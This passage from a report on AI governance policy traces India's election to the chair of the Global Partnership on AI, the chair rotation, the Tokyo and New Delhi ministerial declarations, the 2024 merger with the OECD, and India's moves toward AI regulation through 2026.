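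The guidelines are much more detailed than anything Sawhney is known to have said, but they have limited force. Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* reported that they rely on existing laws and do not create a statutory system of independent audits or appeals. The guidelines also said that India did not yet need a general AI law. The Press Information Bureau associates several new institutions with them, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 MeitY set up a group of senior officials under Vaishnaw to coordinate AI policy and study AI's effect on jobs, according to Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy*.

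The government's view of legislation then began to change. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, who holds Sawhney's old post, said India might need a new AI law because existing rules had dealt only with the first set of problems. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, quoted him as saying "the time is getting right". Krishnan added that he and his minister had both said earlier they would consider regulation at the right time. A Secretary can evidently discuss regulation in public, at least when the minister has already done so. Prasad had raised bias and privacy in 2020, so Sawhney could probably have discussed them too.

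Vaishnaw went further on 8 October 2026, saying AI must be regulated and a forthcoming consultation would put safety first, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised the consultation paper within a month. The paper was still overdue on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

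## India's election to the chair in 2022, after Sawhney's retirement

Sawhney had been retired for almost nine months when India joined GPAI's three-country chair at the Tokyo summit of 21 and 22 November 2022. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, spoke for India by video link. Sawhney could have contributed to the bid if MeitY began work on it before he left on 28 February, but no known public source gives the date that work began.

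### When India stood for the chair

Digital India reports that India submitted a nomination but does not give the date. The date of the vote is also missing, though the order in which countries held the chair narrows it down. GPAI's members elect one new country a year, and Japan already held the entry-level place for 2022. India won the next election, so the vote almost certainly took place between the Paris summit of November 2021 and 20 November 2022, when MeitY announced the result.

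Sawhney was Secretary for roughly the first quarter of that period. The vote probably came later in the year, because the same ballot filled seats on a committee for 2022–2023. A government might spend months sounding out other members before standing for election, and India could have begun doing so under Sawhney, but there is no evidence that it did.

### More than two thirds of the first preferences

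Singal (2022), in *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that, according to the ministry, India won more than two thirds of the first-preference votes.

GPAI had 25 members at the time, counting the European Union. If every member voted, India got at least 17 first preferences and the other candidates shared at most eight. With 21 voters, India would have needed only 15 to pass two thirds, and with 18, only 13.

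The turnout for the vote is unknown. Representatives of 24 countries and the European Union took part in the ministerial meeting in Tokyo, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That matches the full membership of 25, but the meeting took place after the vote. The Internet Governance Forum's session record, IGF (2022), confirms that Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined at the summit, bringing the total to 29. They joined too late to have voted for India.

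Chandrasekhar tweeted that India had received over two thirds of votes "from member nations", as quoted in Entrepreneur India's *India To Take Over the Chair of the Global Partnership* (2022). He was probably shortening the ministry's statement, though his wording suggests two thirds of the whole membership.

The two-thirds figure comes from India itself. Ministers welcomed India's election in their Tokyo declaration without giving a count, and nobody seems to have published the totals. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the figure, since every other member would have known if it was wrong.

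Canada and the United States came next in the tally and took the two remaining government seats on the Steering Committee. The three countries sharing the chair held the other three automatically. Because the ballot filled the ordinary seats as well as the chair, Canada and the United States may have been seeking those seats rather than the chair. Canada had already chaired GPAI in its first year.

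### Japan took over from France, and India took Japan's old place

Many Indian reports got the handover wrong. Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* gave India the chair a year early, and ETV Bharat tied the change to India's presidency of the G20, which is a separate body. The confusion came from the ministry's announcement, which described India as taking over the chair from France but also listed Japan as Lead Council Chair, France as Outgoing Chair and India as Incoming Chair.

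A newly elected country spent a year in each of three positions. As Incoming Chair it supported the Lead Chair and proposed themes for the experts' work in the following year. It then became Lead Chair, which meant presiding over the Council and speaking publicly for the members, and finished as Outgoing Chair, another supporting role. In Tokyo every country moved along one place:

- Canada finished its year as Outgoing Chair and left the rotation.
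- France moved from Lead Chair to Outgoing Chair.
- Japan moved from Incoming Chair to Lead Chair.
- India entered as Incoming Chair.

France therefore handed the chair to Japan, and India replaced Japan as incoming chair. Japan's ministry said that Japan would chair GPAI for a year from November 2022. GPAI's profile page *Ashwini Vaishnaw* listed India's minister as "Incoming GPAI Council Chair (2022-2023)". India did not take over any position that France had held that year, although MeitY called the event a "symbolic takeover from France" in a release republished by the news portal Indian Bureaucracy.

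| Year | Incoming Chair | Lead Chair | Outgoing Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Japan | France | Canada |
| 2023 | India | Japan | France |
| 2024 | Serbia | India | Japan |

India became Lead Chair around the start of 2024. When Modi opened the New Delhi summit on 12 December 2023, his office still described India as the "current incoming Support Chair" and as Lead Chair for 2024, according to PMIndia. The ministers' declaration the next day named Japan as Lead Chair for 2023.

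In the foreword to GPAI's July 2024 summit report, Jitin Prasada, Chandrasekhar's successor as minister of state, wrote that India had completed six months as Council Chair. Six months before the 3 July meeting was early January, so India probably took over at the start of 2024, although it could have done so when the summit closed on 14 December 2023. Sawhney had been retired for about 22 months by then.

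The choice of hosts may have added to the confusion. Under GPAI's rules, the Lead Chair was to host the annual summit unless members agreed otherwise. But Japan hosted the Tokyo summit at the end of France's year as Lead Chair, and India hosted the New Delhi summit at the end of Japan's. Each host was about to become Lead Chair.

### Guardrails and user harm

Chandrasekhar spoke on both days of the Tokyo summit. On 21 November he promised to work with other members on a framework for using AI to benefit citizens and consumers, with "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm." He said India was building its technology laws around openness, safety and trust, and accountability. He also promoted a planned programme to give AI developers access to anonymised, non-personal data.

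The ministry's release also included economic forecasts, among them an estimate that AI would add $450 billion to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. McKinsey partner Noshir Kaka had given a similar figure in his conversation with Sawhney two years earlier.

At the closing session, Chandrasekhar said that user harm and crime were spreading online and asked members to consider common rules and guidelines on data governance, safety and trust, for the internet as well as AI. He also suggested that GPAI build AI technologies and platforms that all its members could use, and that members cooperate on skills, research and centres of excellence. The news agency ANI's report, which LatestLY republished, has the fullest account.

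Chandrasekhar discussed harm more directly than Sawhney is known to have done, but he did not say which harms he meant or who would enforce the rules. GPAI was also an odd place to propose rules, because the revised terms of reference, which the Council approved the same day, left high-level norms to other bodies. Shared platforms suited GPAI better and were closer to what Sawhney had talked about in 2020.

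### What ministers agreed in Tokyo

The Tokyo declaration (GPAI, 2022) was the first that GPAI's ministers had adopted. They reaffirmed the OECD's AI principles, promised to protect and promote "human-centred values and democracy", and opposed unlawful and irresponsible uses of AI that conflicted with their shared values. They also supported closer work between governments and experts and welcomed plans for a pooled fund for projects.

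These were political commitments with no deadlines, funding or penalties. Still, India was now joining other members' ministers in a text that affirmed democratic values, which its government had left out of its release on joining GPAI in 2020. India was also about to help lead the group, which would have made it awkward to object.

India's stated aim as chair was to give the Global South (loosely, the world's developing countries) a larger part in discussions of how AI could solve social problems. OpenGov Asia attributed this aim to an unnamed government official. The revised terms of reference also gave these countries a slightly larger role by reserving a Steering Committee seat for an emerging or developing country, but members would have negotiated that change before India became chair.

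### The New Delhi declaration

By October 2023, MeitY officials were discussing ideas for India's year as lead chair. Abhishek Singh, who had explained the name of RAISE 2020 when Sawhney was Secretary, told a session of the Internet Governance Forum that India was exploring shared computing infrastructure and datasets for research. His colleague Kavita Bhatia wanted GPAI to have an independent identity, as the World Health Organization does in health. Both points come from an automatically generated summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, so the wording may not be theirs.

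Ministers adopted both ideas in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, they supported India's plan to promote fairer access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms and other resources for AI research. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI, said they would seek more members among low- and middle-income countries, and promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

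The declaration was more specific about risk than the Tokyo one. Ministers listed misinformation, unemployment, unfair or opaque systems, and threats to human rights and democratic values. They said they would work on safe AI in their own countries, through regulation where appropriate.

The day before, Modi had called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI that would cover the testing of high-risk and frontier systems, and he wanted countries to finish it within a fixed time. He also suggested an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green categories. Ministers included neither a deadline nor an audit scheme in the declaration.

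### Joining forces with the OECD

GPAI's independence was already in some doubt. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was due to end that month, and members had failed to negotiate a new one during 2023. They extended the agreement to 30 June 2024 to allow time to find a lasting solution.

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May, according to GPAI's (2024) concept note for the decision. The group developed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The members' representatives chose the joint partnership on 7 March and approved the details on 26 June.

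Prasada chaired the ministerial meeting in New Delhi that announced the agreement on 3 July 2024. In the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), MeitY said the consensus underscored "India's leadership in the global AI discourse". India presided over the decision and, according to Singh, had worked closely with the OECD and other members on the plan. But the hosting agreement was running out, so members would have had to decide something that year whoever held the chair.

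India does not belong to the OECD, so the most important term for it was probably equal footing, under which the agreement gave every member the same part in discussions and decisions. Decisions now required consensus, whereas GPAI had previously settled most disputes by a two-thirds vote. In return, GPAI came under the OECD's rules of procedure, including its budget rules, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that ministers had promised seven months earlier.

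The outside experts lost some formal power. They had held half the seats on the old Steering Committee, which could make decisions, while the new Steering Group only prepares proposals. The main working body, the Plenary, consists of governments. Business, civil society, trade unions and the heads of the expert groups attend it as observers. GPAI's experts merged with the OECD's own network.

The agreement did less for the Global South than the growth in membership suggests. GPAI went from 28 countries to 44, not counting the European Union, but all 16 additions were OECD members. They included Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, and most of the others were European. In the July 2024 summit report, MeitY wrote that countries of the Global South had "acknowledged and appreciated" India's role in giving them a voice. This is the host's own assessment, and the membership list only modestly supports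 it.

The agreement also seems to have shortened India's time in the chair. Digital India had expected India to serve as Outgoing Chair in 2025, but the new structure provides only for a chair or co-chairs. Serbia and Slovakia were the co-chairs for 2025, according to the record of the December 2024 Council meeting in Belgrade (GPAI, 2024).

### GPAI in 2026

GPAI still exists under its own name and has an expert community of more than 500 people. Each new member commits to pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD. Malta and Saudi Arabia are the only countries to have joined since the 2024 agreement, and Senegal is still the only African member.

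The Council returned to New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. MeitY hosted the meeting, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired it. According to GPAI's (2026) summary, the members planned to study AI agents, track countries' computing capacity, and write a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership. They also planned to examine AI's effect on agriculture, the subject they had made a priority at India's summit in 2023.
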